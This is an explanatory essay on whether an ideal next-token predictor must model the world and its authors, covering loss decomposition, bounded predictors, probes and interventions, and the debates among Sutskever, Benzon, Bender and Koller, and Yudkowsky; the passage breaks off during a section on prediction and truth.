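# Arguments from an ideal predictor to what trained language models must compute

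## What is a language model trained to predict, and what would an ideal predictor be?

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. The models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are large neural networks, whose output is determined by a vast number of adjustable values called parameters. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, developers adjust the parameters until the network predicts existing text, such as web pages, books and code, well. They do not enter rules of grammar, facts about geography or theories of human behavior by hand.

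According to the well-known ideal-predictor argument, a model that predicts text well enough must in some way model the world and the people who write the text. Text describes a world, and people with beliefs and purposes write it, so a predictor that took account of neither would keep making avoidable mistakes. This is an inference from what an ideal predictor of text would need to what a trained language model computes. Whether it works depends a good deal on what "ideal" and "computes" mean, and people who argue about it often use these words differently.

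### Tokens, pretraining and the loss

Before text reaches a network, software splits it into tokens, which are usually words or parts of words from a fixed list. Williamson (2026), in *AI and humanity's long conversation*, splits "I've never tickled an echidna!" into ten tokens, keeping "never" whole and dividing "echidna" into "ech", "id" and "na". Given the tokens so far, the network outputs the probability that each token on the list comes next.

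Multiplying a model's next-token probabilities along a document gives a probability for the whole document, and any distribution over documents can be factored into next-token probabilities. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, point out that the two descriptions are statistically equivalent and differ only when the computation they require is taken into account.

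Training scores the probability that the network gave to the token that came next. The score is minus the logarithm of that probability, and the loss is the average score over many tokens. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, so a token that received probability 1/2 scores one bit, a token that received 1/8 scores three, and a token that received probability 1 scores zero. (With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.) After each batch of text, the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly in a direction that would have lowered the loss. Williamson quotes samples from a small network trained on Shakespeare, which produced near-random letters after 200 such steps and text that just about passes for verse after 2,400.

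At every position in training, the network receives the true preceding text, regardless of what it predicted earlier (*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, 2026). The loss therefore measures only how well the network predicts when the preceding text is genuine. When a trained model writes, it draws a token from its own probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats, so its mistakes become part of its input. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) warns against confusing these two procedures. Researchers call a network that has had only pretraining a base model. The models in products have had further training, towards goals such as useful answers and working code.

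### The entropy floor and the excess loss

The loss on fresh text cannot fall to zero, because text is partly unpredictable. Suppose that at some point in a story the next word is "tea" with probability 0.8 and "coffee" with probability 0.2, and nothing in the preceding text allows a better prediction. A model that outputs exactly these probabilities has a loss of 0.32 bits when the word is "tea" and 2.32 bits when it is "coffee". Its average loss is 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32, or 0.72 bits, which is the entropy of the choice and the lowest average any predictor can achieve. A model that gives each word probability 0.5 has a loss of one bit either way, and the extra 0.28 bits come from its wrong probabilities.

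Overconfidence raises the loss even more. A model that puts 0.99 on "tea" and 0.01 on "coffee" correctly ranks "tea" as likelier, but its loss averages 1.34 bits, compared with 1 bit for a model that puts 0.5 on each. So the loss rewards accurate probabilities, not just picking the likeliest word.

The same split holds for whole texts. Write P for the true distribution of the source and Q for the model's distribution. Then

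loss = entropy floor + excess loss, or L(Q) = H(P) + KL(P ‖ Q).

H(P) is the entropy of the source. The last term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(P/Q) over text drawn from P. It is never negative, and it is zero only when Q matches P. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, states that the identity is exact for any model. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) notes that lowering the loss is the same as bringing Q closer to P, since the entropy does not depend on the model.

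The floor depends on what information the predictor receives. If the author's shopping list would have settled the question about the tea but isn't in the text, the resulting uncertainty counts towards the floor. Majumdar notes that this uncertainty persists even for a perfect model. For ordinary writing, researchers can measure the loss but cannot directly observe how much of it is the floor and how much is the model's error. The lowest loss on recent text among the base models in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) is 0.334 nats per byte, for DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base. This is an upper bound on the floor for that text, but it doesn't determine the floor's exact value.

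### Several ideals under one name

The identity suggests defining the ideal predictor as one with zero excess loss, which means that its probabilities are those of the source. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) state the standard view that the process that generated the data is a perfect model of itself, and that no other model can beat it on average. The definition concerns only the predictor's outputs and doesn't limit its size or running time. It also assumes that the source has definite probabilities. We can write these down for an artificial source, such as a small grammar with fixed odds. For human writing, they are an idealisation that is hard to do without.

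A universal predictor is another ideal, with its own theorems. It starts without knowing the source and weighs all computable sources against the text so far.

Real networks have a fixed size, a limited number of computing steps per token and a finite supply of text to learn from. The best predictor possible within such limits is the bounded ideal predictor. Finzi and colleagues give a formal version. Among all programs that deliver their probabilities within a set number of steps, take the one that minimises

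length of the program in bits + expected loss on the data in bits.

They call the expected loss of the winning program the time-bounded entropy of the data, and it can be far higher than the true entropy. Their most extreme example is a pseudorandom generator, a short program that stretches a random seed into a much longer string. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no fast program can distinguish that string from coin flips. If the seed is 256 bits and the output is a million bits, an ideal predictor with unlimited computing power has a total loss of about 256 bits, since only the seed is uncertain, while a fast predictor has a loss close to a million bits.

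The fast predictor does best by giving every bit even odds, so the bounded ideal predictor of this source contains no trace of the generator. In other cases, a bounded predictor can have reason to represent things that an unbounded one doesn't need. In Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule, a predictor with unlimited computing power can just apply the rule. Finzi and colleagues argue that a limited one does better to learn the shapes that emerge on the grid and how they move, which are not part of the rule. An argument about what an ideal predictor would need to represent may therefore give different answers depending on whether the predictor's computing power is limited.

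A trained network need not reach even the bounded ideal. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the source of the so-called Chinchilla scaling law, fits the loss of a network with N parameters trained on D tokens as

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss of an ideal generative process, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants. The term with N is the extra loss, above E, of a perfectly trained network of size N. The term with D is the further loss that arises because real training takes finitely many steps on a finite sample. Any predictor with the same data would incur some of this further loss, but some may also come from the training procedure, which is not guaranteed in general to find the best network of a given size.

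### A memorised corpus

A lookup table can get a loss of almost zero on the training corpus by storing it word for word and, for each stored beginning, putting nearly all the probability on the stored continuation. Suppose ten documents each reach a point where two continuations have true probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. The ideal predictor's total loss at those points is about 7.2 bits, while the table's is close to zero because it has stored how each document continues.

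The identity above concerns averages over text drawn afresh from the source, so a loss far below the entropy floor doesn't show that the table predicts better than an ideal predictor. On a new document, the table has no entry or gives a vanishing probability to what actually follows, and its loss can be enormous. It is therefore not an ideal predictor of any of the kinds above, all of which, including the bounded and universal ones, have to do well on text they have not yet received.

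Shin and Kim (2026), in *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data*, trained networks on a source for which they could compute the entropy rate, the lowest average loss that knowledge of the source allows. Each token depended only on the one before it, through a known table of probabilities. The networks made many passes over the same two million tokens. In every run the training loss fell far below the entropy rate, while the loss on held-out text fell to a minimum and then rose. In a comparison run with abundant fresh data the rise was at most 0.004 nats, so repetition caused the larger rise under repeated data. *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (2026) likewise argues that if a model predicts familiar strings from an artificial grammar better than complete knowledge of the grammar would allow, the excess must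 come from information about which strings were in the training set.

A less crude table can predict surprisingly well. In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) indexed 360 billion tokens and predicted each next token by finding the longest ending of the current text that occurs in the index, then counting which tokens followed it there. On human-written documents outside the index, the method gave the correct token more than half the probability 47 percent of the time. When the match was at least fifteen tokens long, it did so more than 75 percent of the time. A lot of text repeats other text, so success on unseen text does not by itself prove anything deep about the predictor.

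Still, Liu and colleagues first had to remove documents that overlapped with the test set, because otherwise the table would have contained the answers. They also did not try to compute the table's loss on its own, because its many zero probabilities can make the loss infinite. New combinations of words appear too often for counts to cover them all. For example, when Williamson wrote, Google found no page containing "tickled an echidna".

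A neural network can behave like a lookup table when it has little enough training data. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) found that models begin to generalise once the data exceed their capacity to memorise. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay prompted by the language model GPT-3, conjectures that this happens because a network can memorise examples of addition faster than it can learn a procedure for adding, but cannot store all the arithmetic on the internet. Whether or not this is right, low loss is evidence of more than memorisation only if it is measured on text the network did not train on.

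### Objective and mechanism

A language model's training objective is to assign high probability to the token that actually comes next. Its mechanism is how the trained network computes its probabilities. The loss depends only on those probabilities, so two networks that give the same probabilities get the same loss, even if they compute them differently.

Much of the disagreement over whether language models are "just next-token predictors" comes from inferring a model's mechanism from its training objective. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls one version of this the Redescription Fallacy, which is denying that a system could have some capacity because its workings can be described in less impressive terms. A piano can be described as hammers striking strings, but it still produces harmony. In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and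 Forber (2024) compare a model trained to answer questions about baseball with one trained to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, but that doesn't explain why the baseball model gives such poor advice on whisking an egg. They also argue that later training gives a model a new function, much as Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy. This second argument doesn't apply to base models, which haven't had that later training.

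The mechanism a model learns can be very different from the objective it was trained on. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* describes work at Anthropic on how Claude predicts where a line of text will break, which is a clear case of next-token prediction. Although the training objective specifies neither counting nor helices, the researchers found that the network represents quantities such as the position in the line along helical curves in a six-dimensional space, and compares them by rotating the curves.

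Astral Codex Ten goes on to suggest that, described more abstractly, the inside of such a system is probably a model of the world much like a person's. This may be true, but it doesn't follow from the distinction between levels, because a simple objective implies neither a simple mechanism nor a rich one. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) mentions a program that predicts every next board in tic-tac-toe by looking up the sequence of moves. Tic-tac-toe is small enough for the table to cover every possible game, yet calling the program a model of the game still seems unhelpful. No such table could exist for text, and the ideal-predictor argument needs that fact, or something like it, as a further premise.

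### World models, probes and interventions

A claim about mechanism needs a definition that experiments can test. Here, a world model is a set of internal states that correspond to states of the process behind the data and that the network uses in its predictions. Li and colleagues define the correspondence more precisely. The world W gives rise to text X, and the network turns X into internal activity Z and then Z into its output. The activity contains a world model M if some simple function of Z yields the same result as a simple description of W. The function must be simple because a sufficiently complicated one could do the computation being attributed to the network.

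They add two conditions to rule out trivial cases, which are that an equally simple function should not be able to read M directly from the input or from the output. The first condition is easy to fail. Counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough map of relations such as country to capital, so finding geography inside a network does not show that the network computed it. Li and colleagues treat use in prediction as a separate, stronger requirement, whereas *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) includes it in the definition, as this report does.

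To look for such states, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier or regression that estimates some quantity from the network's internal activity. They run the network on many texts for which they know the quantity's value, fit the probe on some of them and test it on the rest. Success shows that the information is present in an easily readable form, but not that the network uses it. Li and colleagues describe a network whose activity has two parts, with a world model in one part while all later computation draws on the other. A probe would succeed there even though the world model has no effect on the predictions. A linear probe will also often find something because it has thousands of dimensions to choose from. Failure is inconclusive too, because the information may be present in a form too complex for the probe to read.

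An intervention tests whether a network uses an internal state. The experimenter changes the internal activity, leaves the text alone, and checks whether the output changes in the way the altered state implies. The change must be that specific because random damage also changes outputs. Li and colleagues give the example of a 2017 experiment on a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One neuron tracked whether the review was favourable. The network wrote negative continuations when the researchers held that neuron at zero and positive ones when they held it at one.

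So the network used its estimate of the reviewer's mood, but its prediction may have depended only partly on that estimate. Mood alone rarely determines the next character, and a network can combine a genuine world model with many brittle rules of thumb. Li and colleagues suspect that the most one can hope to find in general-purpose systems is a world model that operates on only some kinds of input.

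## Why would predicting text require modelling the world and its authors?

In March 2023, OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, gave probably the best-known statement of the ideal-predictor argument. He told Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that a network that compresses the statistical correlations in text really well learns "some representation of the process that produced the text", though it may seem to learn only the correlations. He called text "a projection of the world". According to Thompson's transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he thought the network learned about people, their motivations and their situations, and that the better it predicted text, the more detail it learned.

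Later that month he put it more strongly, telling the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that predicting the next token well means that you "understand the underlying reality that led to ...". He held that next-token prediction could reveal the thoughts, feelings and ideas that make people act as they do. It is unclear whether he meant that good prediction requires understanding or that it amounts to understanding. An argument could support only the first reading.

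Sutskever used the example of a detective novel to explain to Huang why better prediction should bring more understanding. After a complicated plot, the detective gathers everyone on the last page and is about to name the culprit, so the next token is the name. If there are six suspects, a predictor that can only identify them gives each a probability of 1/6, and its loss on the name is 2.6 bits. A predictor that can work out who did it and gives the right suspect a probability of 0.95 has a loss of 0.07 bits. Solving the crime therefore lowers the loss, even though the training objective doesn't mention crimes.

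The murderer in this example is fictional, however. An author chose the culprit and planted clues to match, so a predictor might do better by modelling the author than by modelling the crime. Experienced readers often suspect the least suspicious character for this reason. The example also concerns what a predictor would gain, not what GPT-4 could do. When Huang suggested that naming the murderer takes a fair amount of reasoning, Sutskever replied that the networks' reasoning was not yet as good as some of their other abilities, and that it improved when they could think out loud.

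The pseudonymous writer Janus had reached a similar view by a different argument in the essay *Simulators*, published in September 2022. Janus argued that if the loss on unseen text kept falling, a model would eventually have to predict every pattern that language records, including common-sense reasoning and people's pursuit of goals. According to a summary on Astral Codex Ten, Janus compares such a model to the laws of physics, because it plays out texts as physics plays out events. The characters in a text may have goals and beliefs that the model itself doesn't have. One user asked a GPT model a question and got a poor answer, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer it and got a good one. On Janus's account, the model was continuing a document both times, but only the second document called for a clever character.

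These statements draw on an older idea, that prediction and compression measure something like intelligence. In 1951 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess passages of English letter by letter and used their errors to estimate how predictable the language is. A model that predicts text can also be used to compress it, because a program can store a token that the model gave probability p in about −log₂ p bits. The model's total loss on a text is therefore very nearly the length of the compressed file. Since 2006 the Hutter Prize has rewarded programs that compress an extract from Wikipedia without losing anything. The size of the decompression program counts too, so nobody can win by hiding the text in it. According to Thompson's transcript, Sutskever believed from OpenAI's early days that to compress data really well you "must extract all the hidden secrets" in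 it. This is false in general for a predictor with limited computing power, since the pseudorandom string described earlier contains a 256-bit secret that no fast program can extract.

### Five premises and three conclusions

Eliezer Yudkowsky and the essayist Gwern Branwen have published versions of their own, and the argument is still in use. Miessler (2026), in *Ilya Explains How LLMs Create a World Model*, quotes the March 2023 passage and rests the case largely on Sutskever's authority, since few people were closer to the creation of these systems. But the argument doesn't have to rest on authority. Written out, it has at least five premises:

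1. A process that involves the world and people's minds produces the text.
2. The probabilities of the next token, given the text so far, depend on the state of that process.
3. Beyond some point, a predictor can lower its loss only by responding to differences in that state.
4. No shortcut supplies this sensitivity, where a shortcut is any way of getting the probabilities right without internal states that correspond to states of the process.
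5. Training finds a network that achieves the lower loss.

Premise 2 needs some care, because the predictor never observes the state. It receives only text, which makes some states likelier than others. Writing s for the state,

P(next token | text) = Σₛ P(s | text) × P(next token | text, s).

The text determines the left-hand side, and the state enters through the two factors on the right.

To illustrate premise 3, suppose that in a collection of stories a woman hears a knock at the door. In half of them, the earlier text implies that she is expecting her brother, and the next word is "He" with probability 0.9. In the other half she is expecting nobody, and the probability is 0.5. A predictor that ignores this difference does best by always giving "He" a probability of 0.7, and its average loss on whether the word is "He" is 0.88 bits. One that responds to the difference averages 0.73. In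 general, treating several states alike raises the lowest achievable average loss by the amount of information that distinguishing them would have added about the next token. This increase is zero when the states all lead to the same probabilities. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) decomposes the best achievable loss for any encoding of hidden world states to study when next-token training selects for representations that track the world. Training can't always select for them, since a fact that never affects what anyone writes has no effect on the loss.

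People draw at least three different conclusions from premises like these. The weakest is that the loss rewards modelling the world and its authors. This requires only premises 1 to 3. A stronger conclusion is that a trained model's outputs reflect the relevant distinctions, so that its probability for "He" rises when the woman is expecting her brother. This also requires premise 5, and researchers can test it by giving the model suitable texts. The strongest conclusion is that the network contains a world model. This requires premise 4. A network might raise the probability of "He" whenever the word "brother" occurs in the last few hundred tokens. Its outputs could be perfect on these stories even if nothing in it corresponded to who is at the door.

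### The world, or what people think about it?

Bill Benzon objects to the first premise in New Savanna's *How far can next-token prediction take us?* (2024), a reply to Sutskever's remarks to Patel. He accepts that text comes from people who are aware of the world, but argues that the world itself isn't in the tokens. In his view, a statistical model of text may well approximate how people think and what they mean by their words, but can do no more than that. He compares this to somebody who became very good at predicting what appears on maps, who might have learned only how people represent terrain.

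The comparison also suggests a reply, since maps by different surveyors agree and the simplest explanation is the terrain. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) makes the more general claim that a model that includes the facts behind people's statements assigns those statements a higher probability than a model that treats the statements as basic. A single fact, such as a property of a chemical compound, can explain what people write in many contexts, each of which would otherwise need its own explanation.

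The paper introduces this as an assumption, not a theorem, and I think its plausibility varies.

The argument that predicting text requires modelling the world is stronger for facts that many writers observed independently than for facts they copied from each other. If everyone who wrote about a distant island had relied on the same mistaken traveller, a predictor would gain nothing by representing the real island. Likewise, a predictor of posts on a flat-earth forum has to predict flat-earth claims, whatever it represents about the planet.

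Sutskever had addressed this objection before Benzon wrote, saying that information about the world slowly leaks into text. According to Thompson's transcript, he said that networks trained only on text know that red is more similar to orange than to blue, although they have never received any light. He described the difference between text and images as an exchange rate, with some things taking far more text to learn. But colour similarity is partly a fact about human perception, which Benzon already allows a model to learn, so the example does little to answer him. Better examples might be timestamps, instrument logs and the output of computer programs, which enter the training text without passing through anyone's beliefs. Benzon is still right to correct the slogan about projection, because the world affects the tokens of most text only through the people who write it. For that text,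 the loss rewards modelling the world only as far as it shows in what they write.

### Form without meaning

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller raised a different objection in 2020 with a thought experiment about an octopus. The octopus taps an undersea cable and follows the messages between two people, but it never observes the world they share. According to Cheng and Cotterell's summary in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026), Bender and Koller argue that the octopus cannot learn meaning because meaning depends on what speakers intend to communicate and on the world outside language.

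They may be right about meaning, but that would not affect the five premises. Suppose that messages about a storm usually precede messages about damaged roofs. An octopus that predicts well might have an internal state that is active during storms and use it to anticipate messages about damaged roofs. That state would count as part of a world model as defined earlier, even if the octopus had no idea what rain is. The objection applies to the ideal-predictor argument only when its supporters infer "understands" from "represents" without a further premise.

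There is also a purely quantitative question, which is how much of a speaker's intended meaning the words determine. Cheng and Cotterell write M for the meaning, U for the utterance and C for the context, and split the uncertainty that remains once the utterance is known:

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U).

The first term on the right is the ambiguity that remains even for a listener who knows the context. The second is the ambiguity that the context would resolve but the utterance alone cannot. They use this to derive an upper bound on how often any method can recover the meaning from the utterance, however much text it has learned from.

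Cheng and Cotterell tested the bound on about 905,000 short lines of Chinese television subtitles. Mandarin speakers can leave out a pronoun when the situation makes it clear, and a fifth of the lines omitted one. They ran the lines through six models with 2 to 14 billion parameters and trained a small network to identify the intended pronoun from each model's internal activity. The theoretical ceiling on accuracy was about 93 percent. Copying the pronoun where there was one and guessing "I" elsewhere gave 85 percent, and the models did not do much better, including three also trained on images.

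However, the models received each line in isolation. Cheng and Cotterell count earlier conversation as part of the context, so a model given the whole dialogue has some of the information these models lacked. Where the text leaves the meaning open, the ideal predictor spreads its probability over the possible meanings. This ambiguity limits how much it can infer about the speaker, but doesn't justify ignoring what the text does reveal.

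### Circumstances that the text leaves out

A predictor can match the source perfectly and still mislead. *Formalizing the Sufficiency Gap* (Corielli, 2026) shows this with a source of zeros and ones that has two hidden regimes. In one regime the digits strictly alternate, and in the other each digit is a fair coin flip. The predictor receives only the digits. If the latest digits alternate, it assigns some probability π to the alternating regime, so its probability that the next digit will alternate is (1 + π)/2.

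Suppose π, the predictor's probability for the alternating regime, is 0.8. The predictor then assigns probability 0.9 to alternation, and the entropy of its prediction is 0.47 bits. If the source is actually flipping coins, the true entropy is 1 bit, so the predictor is overconfident. More training could not correct this, because 0.9 is the right probability given the digits alone, but outside evidence would help. If a signal that identifies the regime correctly 90 percent of the time indicates coin flips, the predictor's probability for the alternating regime falls from 0.8 to 0.31. Corielli proves that such a signal makes the coin-flip regime more likely than the alternating one exactly when the signal's reliability exceeds π.

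Although Corielli presents the example as a limitation, it fits premise 2 rather well. The best predictions of the digits depend on how probable each hidden regime is, and ignoring the regimes would raise the average loss. The predictor still cannot determine which regime holds. Sutskever says that good prediction means understanding the reality behind a token, but an ideal predictor of text is only guaranteed to have the right probabilities for the realities that might be behind it. The example also doesn't establish an internal world model. Simple arithmetic on the output gives π, so the example fails the condition that Li and colleagues set to exclude trivial cases.

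### Shortcuts and what training finds

Premise 4 is much easier to believe for some tokens than for others. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) uses the sentence "The Earth revolves around the ..." to illustrate how much a model must recognise to predict "sun", including grammar and factual associations. But the phrase is so common that a table of stored text would predict the word without any knowledge of astronomy. A new detective novel is a better example, since no table contains its ending. Even there, a predictor could improve on 1/6 by learning which kinds of character are usually guilty.

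*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* describes a shortcut that training makes available. During training, the network always receives the true preceding tokens, so it can sometimes predict the later steps of a solution from the earlier ones without learning how to find the solution. The paper constructs a minimal planning task on which two quite different architectures, the Transformer and Mamba, fail when they have to produce the answer themselves, even on problems of the same kind as those in training.

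The transformer, the architecture behind most language models, can look back at any earlier token. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) argue that this design therefore does not encourage the model to compress the past into a compact state with consistent rules for updating it, and that the solutions it learns often generalise poorly. To encourage such compression, they also train the network to predict its own next internal state.

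*I Predict Therefore I Am* gives a more favourable result. It assumes a source that first selects hidden concepts, each with a limited number of possible values, and then generates tokens from them. Under further conditions, it proves that next-token prediction leads to internal representations that approximate the logarithms of the concepts' probabilities given the text. This comes close to the strongest of the three conclusions, but only for a source built from discrete concepts, and whether human writing is enough like such a source is an open question. Sutskever has become more reserved about what training achieves. In a second interview with Patel, in November 2025, he suggested that inadequate generalisation might help explain why models do better on tests than in practical use.

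### "It only predicts"

Some critics argue instead that a language model cannot understand anything because it only predicts the next token. Astral Codex Ten replies that natural selection shaped the human brain for survival and reproduction, but a person doing a sum is not thinking about either. According to predictive coding, a theory in neuroscience, the brain also learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input. If that theory is right, the critics' argument would imply that people don't understand anything either.

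This is a good reply to the inference, which commits the Redescription Fallacy, but it gives no positive reason to believe that language models understand. A table of tic-tac-toe games also predicts, and the baseball and baking models that Grzankowski, Downes and Forber compare show that we can conclude little about a system from the fact that it predicts.

A system trained to predict one token at a time can still learn to look ahead. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* points out that looking ahead often improves the immediate prediction. For example, working out where a chess move leads helps to predict whether a strong player will make it. When the network makes an error at one token, training also adjusts the computations at earlier tokens that contributed to it. The network can therefore learn to do work early that is useful only later, even if this makes the next prediction somewhat worse.

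The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has a better argument than the bare inference. *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over*, in The New Atlantis, quotes him as saying that language models are incapable of understanding "due to their lack of generative world models". This is a claim about mechanism, and experiments can provide evidence for or against it. The article counters with the 2017 network in which one neuron tracked the mood of Amazon reviews. That neuron is far from a generative world model, but it does represent something about the person writing.

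## Is predicting a text harder than writing it?

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (GPT is OpenAI's series of language models), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) argues that predicting what somebody will write often takes more ability than writing it, because the predictor has to work out words that the writer was free to choose. He therefore rejects the inference that a language model never needs to be cleverer than the people whose text it predicts. The reasoning behind that inference is that people wrote every word of the training text, so a perfect model of those people would be enough.

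### Factors, hashes and experiments

Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. A writer who picks the primes 89 and 97 only has to multiply them to write "8633, 89, 97". A predictor receives 8633 first and has to factor it to predict the rest. Factoring a four-digit number is easy, but no known method would let an ordinary computer factor the product of two primes with several hundred digits each in a reasonable time, though it could multiply them in a fraction of a second. The predictor's loss is zero if it can factor the number, and about 3.3 bits for each digit it has to guess if it can't.

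Cao and Vempala make this precise for documents of the form "The prime factors of m are p₁ × p₂." They assume, as cryptographers commonly do, that no efficient algorithm can factor products of two large random primes more than 1 percent of the time. An efficient program can still produce such documents with exactly the right probabilities if it chooses the primes first and then puts their product at the front. An efficient program that works token by token can't match those probabilities, because if it did, anyone could factor m by giving it the words up to "are" and reading its continuation. For long enough numbers, its distribution over documents differs from the true one by at least 0.99, on a scale where 1 means no overlap.

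The difficulty comes entirely from the order of the text. If the page listed the factors first, a predictor would only have to multiply. As with the pseudorandom string described earlier, a bounded ideal predictor would do best to spread its probability over the digits, and it might contain nothing about factoring. Yudkowsky says that GPT obviously won't succeed with primes of any significant size. He claims only that no law limits a predictor to using as much intelligence as the writer had.

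He makes the same point with cryptographic hashes, which are short strings that a computer can easily calculate from a text but cannot feasibly turn back into it. Suppose a page gives each hash before its text. A generative adversarial network, which learns to produce output that a second network cannot tell from real data, could choose any text and compute its hash. A language model, given the hash, has to assign high probability to the particular text that somebody else chose.

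Other examples are closer to ordinary writing. The results section of a scientific paper reports the outcome of an experiment that the researchers ran because they couldn't be sure what would happen. People may revise an essay for days, while a language model must predict each token with a fixed number of layers. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* borrows an example from Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in which doctors record the symptoms of patients with a disease that nobody understands. A doctor needs no theory of the disease to record that a bat farmer arrived with a cough and later developed a fever, but predicting the fever reliably might require one.

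The essay *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* adds a case in which the author isn't human. Stockfish is a chess program that plays far better than any person, and people post records of its games online. A model that predicted these records as well as possible would have to play at Stockfish's level, even though people typed them in. The essay suggests thinking of the entire universe as the author of the internet, and of humans as the part that touches the keyboard. It acknowledges that a GPT model might be unable to learn superhuman chess, and argues only that human authorship of the text doesn't rule out learning it.

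According to *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models* (2025), Ruoss and colleagues trained a transformer on 15 billion move evaluations from the chess engine Stockfish. It chose the engine's preferred move 63.5 percent of the time and reached a grandmaster-level rating against people online. So a transformer can acquire a good deal of Stockfish's skill. But the result doesn't show that a model could learn the same skill from ordinary text, because evaluations of individual moves are a much richer source than the game records on the web.

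### Does a hard task make a clever solver?

Yudkowsky called it a "naked mathematical truth" that the task GPTs train on is harder than being a human. A commenter on the post agreed that human intelligence is not a ceiling for text prediction, but rejected this comparison.

The critic pointed out that human brains also predict signals from the senses. If resources are unlimited, that task is as demanding as predicting the internet. For example, perfectly predicting what reaches a physicist's eyes at a particle collider would require understanding the collisions. In the limit, both tasks amount to understanding everything that can be understood about the universe. A fair comparison would have to specify how well each system must perform, and even then it might not yield a ranking. Humans would fail to match GPT-4 at predicting text, and GPT-4 would fail at what humans do with their senses.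 A phone can store a random 50,000-digit number that no ordinary person can memorise, but that doesn't make it more intelligent than a person.

More importantly, we can infer little about whoever attempts a task from how difficult it is. Offering someone a million dollars to prove within five minutes that P ≠ NP, a famous open problem in computer science, would not make them any cleverer. People also try to predict lottery numbers, and we don't learn much about their abilities from the fact that this is impossible.

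The critic argues that the important question is how a system uses its limited resources, and that it will put effort into predictions it can easily improve. Yudkowsky imagines a mind that hears someone invent the words "morvelkainen bloombla ringa" and assigns a 20 percent probability to the next one being "mongo". The critic replied that such a mind is closer to an incomprehensible god than to any system we might build. A limited predictor that recognised a list of made-up words would do better to direct its effort elsewhere. To learn how a network thinks, then, one has to examine its data, architecture and limits, which might lead it to reason as people do or to predict people in a very inhuman way.

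Yudkowsky answered that he had been rebutting the argument that a model trained to imitate human text cannot become smarter than the people who wrote it. He had meant that being human is not enough to solve GPT's task. He agreed that predicting text perfectly is not harder than perfectly solving the tasks humans evolved for. The critic agreed that the argument Yudkowsky was rebutting fails.

Both sides therefore accept that the training objective continues to reward improvement beyond human ability, and that GPT-4 fell short of humans in many ways. A commenter who defended the post argued that better inference would still lower the loss for a model of roughly human ability. That seems right, but it leaves open whether training will find the improvement, or whether some easier improvement is available first. Another commenter objected that the title makes a claim about what GPTs are, while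 the examples support only a claim about their training task. This is a good objection, and it draws on the earlier distinction between mechanism and objective.

### The actress and her character

Yudkowsky also distinguishes making an error from predicting it. He compares a predictor to an actress who knows somebody well enough to guess which mistakes they will make. She can play that person, mistakes included, without being as prone to error herself.

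The critic doubted that this would be an efficient way to predict. The simplest way to predict a systematic error may be to run the same faulty procedure that produced it, while a random error is as unpredictable as a lottery draw. The disagreement affects what a network has to represent, because a network that only ran a novice's procedure could leave out what the novice had overlooked.

Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, ran a test close to this one on Maia-2, a transformer that predicts people's chess moves from the position and the players' ratings. They collected more than a million positions in which the model predicts a blunder when the rating is low and the best move when it is high. They then trained probes to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, in the model's internal activity. The probes were about 96 percent accurate, and their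 accuracy hardly varied with the rating. So the model's internal activity still carried information about the threats when the model was predicting the moves of a player who would miss them.

Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the last layer, which turns the model's internal activity into a choice of move, to give the best move instead of the likely one. On positions outside the training set, the share of best moves at the lowest ratings rose from 14.4 to 82.8 percent.

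This favours the actress, though not conclusively. Many of the concepts are plain facts about the board, which a probe might find in any network that had processed the position. The retraining is better evidence, but the new layer was trained on examples of best moves and may have learned some chess from them. Maia-2 had also trained on the games of strong players, so it could have learned good moves from those. The experiment shows that a predictor of weak players can contain more chess knowledge than those players have, but it doesn't show that the predictor can contain more than all of its sources.

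### Prediction and truth

Another objection, from August 2025, is that better prediction eventually stops bringing a model closer to the truth. Pretraining moves a model's probabilities toward those of the text people write, including their errors. At first this also moves them toward the truth, since a 9 usually follows "5 + 4 =". Later, the model improves by predicting people's errors more exactly.

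Suppose that 70 percent of the people who answer a certain riddle online give the same wrong answer and the rest give the right one. The ideal predictor gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.7, and its average loss is 0.88 bits. A model that had solved the riddle and gave the right answer a probability of 0.99 would have an average loss of about 4.7 bits, so training would raise the probability it gives to the wrong answer.

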